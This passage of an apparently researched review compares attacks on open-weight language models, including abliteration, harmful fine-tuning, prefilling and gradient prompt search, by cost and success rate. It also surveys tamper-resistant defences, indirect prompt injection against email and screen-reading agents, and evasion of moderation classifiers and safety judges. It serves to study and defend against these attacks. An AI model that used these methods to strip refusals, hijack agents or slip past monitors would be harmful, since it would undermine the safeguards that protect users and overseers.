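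The resulting models still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its own "High" risk threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what was available in biology, but it did not much advance what such models could do. OpenAI had a stake in these results because it used them in deciding to release the model. The experiment is still a strong test of the edit, since few attackers have OpenAI's training expertise or computing power. Even this expensive edit gave less help than a stronger model could have given, so an attacker who needs more capability gains more by switching to a better open-weight model than by choosing a better attack, whether an edit or a prompt.

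### GLM-5.3

That better model, at least for hacking, arrived in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.3 with open weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

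*Open weights, no brakes*, by the blogger Jeroen Vonk (2026), gives success rates for three different attacks. Telling the model that it was taking part in a security exercise worked 64% of the time. Prefilling its reasoning, so that it seemed to have already decided to go ahead, worked 92% of the time, and abliteration worked every time. Anthropic ran each variant 50 times, so the difference between prefilling and abliteration is about four runs, which could easily be chance.

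Abliteration took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400. It reduced refusals of clearly harmful requests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no loss on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. The $3,200 difference is one of the few published figures for how much money experience saves in these attacks. It also suggests that much of the computing went into working out how to edit the model, since abliteration itself needs no training.

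At these prices, abliteration is poor value for someone with only a few requests. Prefilling costs almost nothing, and an attacker can try again when it fails. Over 1,000 requests, abliteration at $4,400 would produce 80 more successes than prefilling each request once, or $55 for each extra success. Abliteration compares better with prompt search, because GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware and a search would occupy several processors at once. If each search used eight processors for an hour and cost $16, abliteration would break even after 275 requests, or after 75 for the experienced team. Nobody has published the cost of a GCG search on this model.

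Long tasks may favour editing the weights more than these sums suggest. In one of Anthropic's sessions, a smaller version of the model worked for eight hours to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A model working alone for that long has many chances to refuse. If it had a 1% chance of refusing at each of 100 independent steps, it would finish only 37% of the time. An adversarial prompt would have to keep working through all of those steps, while an edit to the weights automatically applies at each one.

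Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Vonk points out that a report on the dangers of open weights suits the company commercially. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place, but Anthropic's service does not let customers prefill Claude's reasoning, and customers cannot abliterate weights they do not have. According to Vonk, the cover story was the only one of these attacks that Anthropic could try on Claude through the service, and Claude refused. The difference in results therefore mostly reflects who controls the copy of the model, and is weak evidence that Claude's refusal training is harder to undo.

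The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does not sell models, but it assesses Chinese models on behalf of a rival government. In July, CAISI (2026) judged the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, to be mixed and found that they allowed help with developing software exploits. Its assessment of GLM-5.3, dated 17 September, focused mainly on capability. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading US models.

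Anthropic and CAISI disagree about how close GLM-5.3 comes to the best closed models. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on a web browser's engine, Anthropic counted complete successes in 50 of 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 of 410 for its own restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 61.1% and the best US model 100%, but it took the best of three attempts and awarded partial credit, so its scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. CAISI's results suggest a larger gap between what an attacker could do with an edited GLM-5.3 and with the best closed model.

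For some work, an attacker may not need to get past any refusals. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It does refuse when asked outright to attack a critical system, so its refusals evidently depend a great deal on a task's wording and setting.

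Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings, AsiaOne reported. According to Baptista and Chen, the company described several layers of protection at the launch: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with a downloaded copy. Z.ai had also held back the weights for two weeks for more safety work.

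FAR.AI's results on other Chinese models make Anthropic's findings easier to believe. Besides the test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies ran a gradient-based prompt search and a weight edit on the same 2026 model with the same budget. Che and colleagues ran both, but on versions of one model from 2024 and with unmatched budgets. Hossain and colleagues did not test prompt attacks, and Anthropic did not use a gradient search on GLM-5.3. Young edited models from 2026 but did not attack them through prompts. *Claudini* gives the best recent figures for prompt search, but it tested a safety classifier and did not edit it.

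The gap matters because both kinds of attack have improved. GCG from 2023 and a single fine-tuning run are poor proxies for the best prompt search of 2026 and the best of 40 fine-tuning runs, respectively. The arithmetic above suggests that weight edits would outperform prompt searches given equal compute on models with ordinary refusal training, but it assumes that searches run to full length and that fine-tuning works about as well on new models as on old ones. A direct test would give each attack the same number of operations, counting failed attempts and the tuning of settings. It would also include prefilling and score all the attacks on new requests that none of them had used.

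Even fewer studies compare quality. Researchers have measured how edits change exam scores and have used automatic judges to rate how harmful the answers are, but they haven't tested whether experts would get better help from an edited model or from the original under an adversarial prompt. They have hardly measured how much skill each attack requires. Prompt search and fine-tuning both rely on public software, but it is unknown how many hours a newcomer would need to make either one work on a model the size of GLM-5.3.

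## Safeguards built to survive tampering

Prompt search looks wasteful because editing the weights costs so little, but a developer might be able to raise that cost. In the earlier example, a $200 edit broke even with $2 searches after 100 requests. If a safeguard raised the cost of a successful edit to $20,000, the break-even point would move to 10,000 requests, and an attacker with fewer requests would spend less by searching for prompts.

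A tamper-resistant safeguard shifts attackers from editing the weights to using adversarial prompts only if it makes every kind of edit difficult, since attackers will use whichever is easiest. Adversarial prompts must also still work on the protected model, and prefilling must fail, because it takes less effort than either adversarial prompts or weight edits. Finally, attackers need a reason to use this model instead of an unprotected one of similar ability.

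### Training against simulated attackers

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built fine-tuning attacks into the training of the model they wanted to protect. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_safe(a(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

Here, a is a fine-tuning attack drawn at random from a set, a(θ) is the model after that attack, and E is the average over attacks. L_safe is low if the attacked model is still safe, L_retain is low if the unattacked model still handles ordinary text well, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses. Each training step runs short attacks on the current model and computes the gradient of L_safe at the attacked weights. It then applies that gradient to the pre-attack weights, because tracing the gradient back through the whole attack would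 take too much computation.

The choice of L_safe mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximize the attacker's loss, the model learned to raise it sharply for only the first few steps, and the simulated attacker soon recovered. They got better results by rewarding high entropy, meaning the attacked model spreads its probability widely over possible next tokens when it processes dangerous text. This eventually held back the simulated attacker at every step.

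They mainly used TAR to protect unlearning. Starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they suppressed its weapons-related knowledge and then trained it to resist up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores 25%, and on unrelated MMLU subjects.

| Subject | WMDP, original model | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attacks | Unrelated subjects, original → TAR |
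|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

With RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, the same attacks brought the biology score back to 64.9%. But the figures after attack are averages, and an attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR was less reliable against methods that train few parameters, such as LoRA, and against some update sizes not used in its training. It also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points.

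TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the protected model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of a HarmBench test set, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama model. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, from 8.1 to 6.3.

Nor does TAR obviously make prompt search more attractive, since the TAR model in Che and colleagues' tests resisted prompts even better than tampering.

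### Making harmful training destructive

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took a different approach with a method called SEAM. An attacker can still train the model on harmful examples, but doing so ruins it. SEAM minimises

L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_h, g_b),

where g_h is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, g_b is the gradient on ordinary ones, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The last term is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. A harmful training step of size η moves the weights by −η·g_h, which changes the loss on ordinary text by about −η(g_h·g_b). Suppose g_h = (1, 0) and g_b = (−0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is −0.8, so a step of size 0.1 raises the ordinary loss by about 0.08, and further steps can add to the damage.

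The other two terms make this trap more effective. L_unlearn makes harmful answers less likely from the start, so the attacker needs more steps, which do more damage. L_refuse keeps the model refusing until then.

In one test on Llama-2-7b, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven categories of harm, then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on examples from the remaining categories. The weakest attack raised its harmfulness score to 11.7%, compared with 27.1% for the undefended model. The strongest attack brought the SEAM model's score to zero but also cut its average on four general tests from 50.9% to 26.6%. The same attack gave the undefended model a harmfulness score of 77.5% and left its general average at 48.9%.

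SEAM had little effect on ordinary use in these tests, lowering the general average by only 0.8 points before any attack. Wang and colleagues report that it survived some attacks adapted to it, including one that tried to preserve ordinary abilities during harmful training. They leave stronger attacks of this kind and very large models to future work.

The trap's more basic limit is that it depends on the attacker following the gradient of the harmful examples. Abliteration deletes a direction without following any gradient, so nothing in SEAM's objective makes abliteration destructive to the model.

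### How small changes overturn a claim

Even against fine-tuning, a safeguard's reported success may not hold up when retested. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR and Representation Noising (RepNoise), which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful answers towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

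The original test always presented the examples in the same order and had no other randomness. Qi and colleagues used the same model file, code, settings, data and judge, but shuffled the examples and repeated the attack five times. For both RepNoise and TAR, changing the random seed was enough to make some attacks succeed. The defences also weakened considerably when Qi and colleagues used a different implementation of the same training procedure, or slightly altered its settings or the format of the test prompts.

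An attacker can exploit this variation by trying again. If a defence holds in 80% of independent runs, an attacker has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of breaking it within five attempts and an 89% chance within ten. Ten attempts cost a few dollars at the prices reported for small models.

These failures all fall within the developers' own threat models, which cover only fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues accept a narrow threat model as long as the developer states it. They compare it to the rating of a safe that can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which lets buyers know not to expect the safe to hold overnight.

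They also found that unlearning methods often left the unwanted information easy to recover, and that a model's WMDP score did not always show whether it had lost the knowledge.

### Attacks that need no training

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, May 2026, revised October) tested SEAM and TAR models against abliteration and prefilling, which fall outside those threat models. Before the attacks, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of requests. Afterwards, the rate was between 16% and 96%, depending on the safeguard, the attack and the test set.

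Abliteration requires choosing a layer and how strongly to delete the refusal direction. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 combinations of layer and strength on Llama-3.1-8B and counted a request as a success if any of them produced a harmful answer. They also report results for fewer combinations, chosen at random. BeaverTails in the table is a collection of harmful questions.

| Safeguard and test set | 1 random combination | 20 random combinations | All 96 combinations |
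|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 4% | 39% | 73% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 4% | 49% | 96% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 5% | 56% | 93% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 19% | 26% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 13% | 52% | 68% |
| TAR, HarmBench | 30% | 66% | 77% |

The last column overstates how well a single edit works. If each of the 96 combinations worked on a random 4% of requests, 98% of requests would have at least one combination that worked. Errors by the judge add up in the same way. A judge that wrongly marked 1% of harmless answers as harmful would record at least one false success among 96 independent harmless answers 62% of the time. The first column understates how well a single edit works, because an attacker would test several combinations and keep a good one. The success rate of the best single edit must lie between the two.

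The premise that one edit works for all requests may not hold against SEAM, since an attacker may need to keep several edited versions of the model and pick out the useful answers. This makes abliteration less convenient, but it still takes less computing than prompt search. A full GCG run uses as much computing as generating roughly 43,000 answers, which is about 450 times as much as generating 96.

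The figures for TAR are less certain than those for SEAM. Kuo and colleagues give 62% as the highest success rate against TAR when discussing their main results, but their breakdown by number of combinations lists rates of 68% and 77%, and the October version still has this discrepancy. In a further BeaverTails test with a different judge, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time against TAR, 98% against SEAM and 99% with no safeguard. TAR did better than SEAM each time, but how much better depends heavily on the measure used.

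The same further test included fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful. The undefended model then gave harmful answers 76.6% of the time, the TAR model 50.4% and the SEAM model 73.4%. SEAM had done far better in its developers' own test, where 20% of the examples were harmful. Its harmfulness score was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. The two tests used different models and training runs, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but SEAM's protection evidently does not hold in every setting.

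Both safeguards also reduce the model's general capability more than their developers' tests indicated. The unprotected Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.0% on MMLU, the SEAM version 63.0% and the TAR version 47.4%. Abliteration changed these scores by at most 1.5 points, so an attacker who removes the refusals loses little additional capability.

Attackers can change both the input and the weights, which can help when either change alone does poorly. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, prefilling succeeded 17% of the time and abliteration 23%, but the two together succeeded 75% of the time. In another test in the paper, abliteration alone succeeded 43% of the time on a model of the same size, which would make the gain from combining them smaller but still large.

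*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reached a similar conclusion with other models, including a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard and SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pretraining. Combining prefilling with a malicious system prompt substantially increased harmful answers, as did deleting the refusal direction from the activations.

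### Training refusals to survive abliteration

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to abliteration. At regular intervals during training, ART finds the layer where deleting the refusal direction most increases the probability of harmful answers. It then abliterates a copy of the model at that layer and updates the weights to make harmful answers less likely in the abliterated copy. A separate loss term preserves ordinary answers.

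ART reportedly reduces the success of abliteration, prefilling and the two combined by 10 to 20 percentage points, though results varied around that range. On Gemma3-1B, it cut the success of abliteration from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. On its own, it also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the success of abliteration from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning.

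Other researchers had earlier trained models to keep refusing after abliteration. According to Young, refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which deletes the refusal signal during training, cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. Training models to spread the refusal over more of the answer limited the drop in refusals after abliteration to at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models.

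Another defence spreads the refusal mechanism over more of the network. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) identified the neurons that a model's refusals most depended on, then gradually switched them off during further training so that the model had to learn to refuse by other means. In tests on four models, attackers who pruned three times as many neurons as before still had little success, and deleting the refusal direction also worked much less well. The models' general abilities stayed largely intact. The models also became more resistant to many ordinary jailbreak prompts, so this defence would not simply push attackers from edits back to prompts.

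### Hiding the signal

Ordinary abliteration requires an estimate of the refusal direction from the model's activations, and a developer can try to make that estimate inaccurate. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) replaced the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and adjusted the parts of the model that take them as input to keep its behaviour the same. The gains were modest. After abliteration, Llama-3-8B's refusal score was 2.16 points higher with the defence than without it, and its MMLU score fell by less than half a point. Gemma-2-9B's refusal score was 14.70 points higher, but the model lost more of its usefulness and produced harmful output about as often as before.

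*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) instead plants a strong false signal, so that the attacker deletes the decoy and leaves the refusals in place. Young reports that it cut the success rate of an automated attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 88.7% to 18%. A related defence lets the attacker remove the refusals but makes most answers to hazardous requests false, which an attacker who checked only for compliance would not notice.

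The most thorough attempt comes from researchers at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained models so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the refusal direction. They measure how far apart the two groups are with

d = (m_h − m_b)² / (v_h + v_b),

where m_h and m_b are the groups' average positions along the direction, and v_h and v_b are their variances. If the averages are 4 and 0 and both variances are 1, then d = 16/2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 0.5 and 0, d falls to 0.125, and the direction that the attacker computes says little about what separates the groups. Driving d to zero could also destroy the refusals, so other terms in the objective reward the model for refusing and answering as it did before, and for refusing even after a compliant opening.

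Brugere and colleagues then compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-7B. Harm scores run from 0 to 1. The automated search looks for the most effective edit.

| Defence | Harm after deleting the averaged direction | Harm after automated search | Harm after prefilling | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
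| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 99% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 100% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 98% |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 54% |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 99% |

ReFAT gave this model almost no protection against abliteration, although it had worked well on Llama-3-8B. ART made prefilling more successful on this model but less successful on Gemma3-1B. The refusal aliases scored as well as INSEP on harm but left nearly half of the model's answers incoherent, so a test that counted only harmful answers would have ranked this damaged model among the safest.

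INSEP barely reduced the usefulness of Qwen2.5-7B. With INSEP, the model scored 78.3% on MMLU, compared with 78.2% for the original, and wrongly refused 6.4% of the harmless test prompts, up from 5.1%. INSEP's advantage was smaller on Mistral-7B.

INSEP's developers designed this comparison and ran the other defences at their default settings. To check whether those settings mattered, they tried 100 configurations of each of five defences on Qwen2.5-7B. The best competitor's overall score, averaged across attacks, was still lower than INSEP's score against the attack it handled worst. The attackers' prompts largely overlapped with those used to train INSEP, but Brugere and colleagues report that it also held up when the attacker used entirely different prompts.

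### The attacks each defence leaves out

INSEP's tests do not cover harmful fine-tuning or attackers who search for a new direction on the protected model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on ordinary models. Young warns that defences that spoil the attacker's estimate of the direction may not work against methods such as ARA, which do not estimate one.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also exclude fine-tuning. *Decoy Direction Optimization* considers only attacks without training, arguing that public abliteration tools are the easiest way to attack a model. That may be true today, but if abliteration stopped working, attackers could turn to fine-tuning, which is also inexpensive.

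*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defends against fine-tuning by adding a layer that blocks the gradients of harmful examples, so that training on them hardly changes the rest of the model. The layer takes a vector h and outputs (hWhᵀ)h, where W is a fixed matrix chosen so that hW is close to zero for harmful examples. Every term of the layer's gradient contains hW or hWᵀ, so the gradient is also close to zero. A second component reverses the layer's distortion and restores the model's normal output.

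In six combinations of model and dataset, this kept the success of harmful fine-tuning close to its level before the attack, although it reduced usefulness more clearly on one dataset. But Huang and colleagues assume that the developer can protect the added components, for example through encryption, and they exclude attackers who delete, bypass or replace them. Attackers can do all three in an ordinary open-weight release. Because the second component cancels the effect of the first, removing both should leave the original, unprotected model.

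Kuo and colleagues tried to close these gaps by combining two defences, adding ART to TAR on Llama-3.1-8B. This gave the best joint result of the safeguards they tested, but fine-tuning still succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. No published defence has yet made both kinds of edit difficult, which would be necessary for prompt search to become the better choice for an attacker.

### Removing the knowledge instead

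All of these methods except unlearning leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and try to keep people from reaching it. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety will probably require eliminating that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, proposes filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

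Unlearning often leaves much of the knowledge in the model, as Che and colleagues' single-update attacks suggested. If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from scratch, which takes more data, computing and expertise than removing a refusal.

A developer has to filter dangerous material out of the training data before the main training run, so the method cannot protect a model that already exists. Legitimate users, such as biologists who work on dangerous diseases, lose the same knowledge as attackers. Filtering suits some dangers better than others. Instructions for producing a particular pathogen come from a fairly narrow set of texts, but the ability to attack software overlaps heavily with the ability to write and repair it, which few developers would give up.

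Where filtering the training data works, it would not give attackers a reason to return to searching for adversarial prompts, because an adversarial prompt, like abliteration, can only stop a model from refusing to use knowledge it already has. An attacker would have to add the missing knowledge through further training, supply it in documents in the prompt, or switch to a model whose developer had not filtered the data.

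## Where gradient-based prompts still have a use

The attacks compared so far all give the attacker harmful output from a private copy of a model. Some attackers want something a private copy cannot supply, such as access to another person's email or a way to post banned material on a popular website. To get it, they have to attack a copy that someone else runs. Even if the developer has published the model's weights, editing a private copy does not change the one under attack, so these attackers have to work through its input. They can search for that input with gradients, write it by hand or have a language model write it.

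### Agents that read hostile text

Suppose a company uses an open-weight model to build an agent that can read incoming email, search files and send messages through software tools. An attacker cannot access the company's server but can send an email with instructions hidden in the text. If the agent follows them as though they came from its user, the attacker has carried out an indirect prompt injection.

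Removing refusals would do little to help this attacker even if it were possible, because sending a message or deleting a file is an ordinary task that the agent would perform if its user asked. Injections work because the model receives the user's instructions and the outside text as one sequence of tokens and can mistake one for the other. The published weights do give the attacker gradients and a private copy for testing injections.

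*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compared GCG, a gradient search, with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a black-box attack that uses only a model's responses, on the AgentDojo benchmark. In TAP, one language model writes injections, another scores the agent's reactions, and the first revises the most promising attempts. AgentDojo simulates agents that handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace chat. After each run, a program checks whether the unauthorised action happened. The table shows the results against Qwen3-4B.

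| | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Success, separate injection for each task | 23.0% | 44.6% |
| Success, one injection for many tasks | 24.1% | 45.2% |
| Time to find an injection for one task | 1.5 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Time to find an injection for many tasks | 21.9 hours | 2.4 hours |

The gradients contributed little to GCG's results. In two of the four domains, the researchers tried choosing tokens at random instead of using the gradient, and the success rate was about 33%, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. Geisler and colleagues had found that random swaps made a search for jailbreaks worse, so gradients may help more with jailbreaking than with hijacking an agent.

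TAP's lead depended on GPT-5, the model that wrote the injections. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them, the success rate for a single injection used across many tasks fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's rate. Models with safety training may also refuse to write injections, whereas a gradient search doesn't need another model to write them. This advantage has probably shrunk as open-weight models have improved, because an attacker can use abliteration to remove a model's refusals and then have that model write the prompts.

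*TopicAttack* (2025) also found that fluent text usually beat gradient-based attacks. In its method, a language model writes a fake conversation that moves gradually from the subject of a web page to the attacker's instruction. The attacker doesn't need to know which model will read it. The paper compared this method with GCG and AutoDAN, another gradient-based method, on 900 questions about documents that contained injected instructions. It tested several defences, including Sandwich, which repeats the user's question after the outside text, and StruQ and SecAlign, which train the model to ignore instructions inside that text.

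| Model and defence | AutoDAN | GCG | TopicAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 85.1% | 96.1% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, Sandwich | 24.9% | 20.0% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 3.1% | 3.8% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2 7B, none | 94.0% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2 7B, Sandwich | 34.2% | 26.4% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2 7B, StruQ | 12.1% | 11.4% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2 7B, SecAlign | 0.6% | 0.6% | 92.0% |

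GCG did best on Llama 3 without a defence, and no attack had much success against SecAlign on that model. TopicAttack did best in the other six rows, often by a very large margin. But if suffixes from the undefended models were reused instead of searching again for each defence, GCG's low figures would reflect that reuse more than a weakness in gradient-based search.

Gradient attacks designed for a particular defence have done much better. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) notes that GCG had succeeded only 4% of the time against StruQ and 0% against SecAlign, but mainly in tests with a single injected instruction to print a fixed phrase. On the same kind of task, *May I have your Attention?* (2025) used gradients to shift the model's attention towards the injected text, and broke SecAlign on 75% of examples with a Mistral model and 20% with Llama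 3. *Claudini* reports a 100% success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model with this kind of training, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. AI agents had developed the attack on unrelated models.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked the same 70-billion-parameter model without gradients. A language model proposed injections, and an evolutionary search kept and varied the better ones. The attack succeeded on 96% of AgentDojo tasks, with a median of 37 queries when it worked. *Claudini*'s gradient attack scored four points higher, but on a much easier task, since it only had to make the model print one word rather than make an agent take an unauthorised action. The gradient attack also had a budget of 10^18 operations per attack, or about 40 minutes on a processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

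### Agents that look at a screen

Gradients are more useful when the agent reads pixels instead of text, because an attacker can adjust pixels in small steps but can't do the same with tokens. Some agents, for example, operate a computer by looking at screenshots.

*MIP against Agent* (2025) used optimised image patches to hijack agents of this kind. On two versions of the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, the patches worked every time when sampling had little randomness, and at least 91% of the time at the most random setting. *AgentHijack* (2026) used the agent's own vision model to optimise a single patch over many screenshots and prompts, then tested the patch on the running agent. This setup matches an attacker who knows the weights of a model that someone else runs.

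An attacker could also put readable instructions in a picture, which requires no gradients, but a person looking at the page might notice them. Nobody can work out a pattern of slightly altered pixels by hand. These experiments do not show that optimised patches work better than ordinary text in an image, which would require testing both on the same agent.

### Published moderation classifiers

Many services screen messages with a separate classifier before a language model or other users see them. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) describes attackers who learn from a service's documentation which open classifier it uses and download a copy. Retraining that copy would not change the classifier the service runs, but attackers can use the copy to measure how close each attempt came to passing and to compute gradients.

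*Claudini*'s 80% success rate against gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is the best evidence that gradients help here. Each attack had a budget of 3 × 10^17 operations, which would take 12.5 minutes at the speed assumed above and cost about $0.42 at $2 an hour. None of the older methods *Claudini* was compared with used a language model to write the attacks, so the comparison omits the approach that beat GCG against agents.

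The attacker must also get the model behind the classifier to comply. If a suffix passes the classifier 80% of the time and the model complies half the time, the attacker gets an answer to 40% of requests, assuming the two are independent. Someone who only wants harmful text could avoid the classifier by running an edited open-weight model at home. The attack makes sense for people who need the service itself, either because its model is much stronger or because they want their message to reach its users.

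Other experiments confirm that moderation models are vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, but the practical threat is less clear. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) fooled Meta's Llama Guard 2 on 80.45% of 2,000 examples, but did so by changing the embeddings, which someone submitting text to a website cannot do. Attacks built on smaller classifiers rarely transferred to Llama Guard 2.

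An attacker may also want a classifier to block harmless content. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) altered the pixels of innocent images by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, and Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 82.8% of them as unsafe in one set of tests, compared with 68.7% for the best competing method. Both figures are for prompts the attacker did not know in advance. Someone could use such an attack to disrupt a service or get another user's posts removed, which they could not do by editing a private copy of the model.

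For text, attackers have good alternatives to gradients. Nasr and colleagues used a search to attack a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent protected by a prompt-injection detector. They succeeded on at least 90% of tasks against three detectors, including Google's Model Armor, whose weights are not public, and on 71% against a fourth, PIGuard. An attack counted as a success only if it got past the detector and redirected the agent. However, the search received each detector's confidence score, which a real service might not reveal.

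*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) got 75% of attacked inputs past a safety classifier by adding a harmless decoy for it to judge. *FlipJev* (2026) used a black-box search to find a short sentence in plain English that lowered the danger scores a safety judge gave to records of agents' actions. The sentence moved all 30 unsafe records in one held-out test towards a "safe" verdict, though not necessarily far enough to change it. The wording mattered, since neutral text of the same length changed the average score by at most 0.01.

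Keeping a classifier's weights secret offers limited protection. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) sent inputs to a hidden classifier and used its decisions to train a substitute that closely imitates it. An attacker could compute gradients on the substitute, but adversarial prompts transfer poorly between classifiers, which suggests the imitation would have to be very good.

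### Using open models to attack closed ones

Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that suffixes found on open models also worked on closed models that they could only query. If this were still generally true, prompt search would be useful for attacking closed models, because an attacker could run the search on an open model and reuse the resulting suffix.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) used a newer gradient method in a similar test. A universal suffix built on Vicuna-7B succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates remained low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. All four closed models are now old. Vicuna's developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so Vicuna and GPT-3.5 may share weaknesses that other pairs of models do not.

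The AgentDojo study tested transfer to more recent models by taking GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and trying them unchanged on seven other models. The table shows the results for injections built to work on many tasks.

| Target | Success |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
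| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% each |

Transfer within the Qwen family could help an attacker who has the hardware for a 4-billion-parameter model and wants to attack a company that runs a much larger Qwen model. Transfer to other developers' models mostly failed. Attacking GPT-5 directly with TAP worked better, but still only 4.7% of attempts succeeded. Over four runs of the search, the attack succeeded at least once for 30% of the combinations of user task and attacker's goal.

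All the injections came from one small model. OpenAI and Google each publish open-weight models alongside their closed ones, but these results do not show whether a suffix built on gpt-oss would work on GPT-5, or whether one built on Gemma would work on Gemini. Searching on several models at once might also improve transfer. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) notes that gradients make this awkward, because each search is tied to one model's tokenizer.

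A suffix that fits its source model best may not be the one that transfers best. In the Qwen tests, injections built for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on the source model but only 24.7% on Qwen3-32B. Those built for many tasks succeeded less often on the source but more often on Qwen3-32B. *AnchorRep* (2026) found something similar when reusing suffixes on other requests. Its most widely applicable suffix worked in 93.1% of these attempts, although the search had not brought its loss very low. The researchers suspect that further optimisation fits a suffix too closely to one request.

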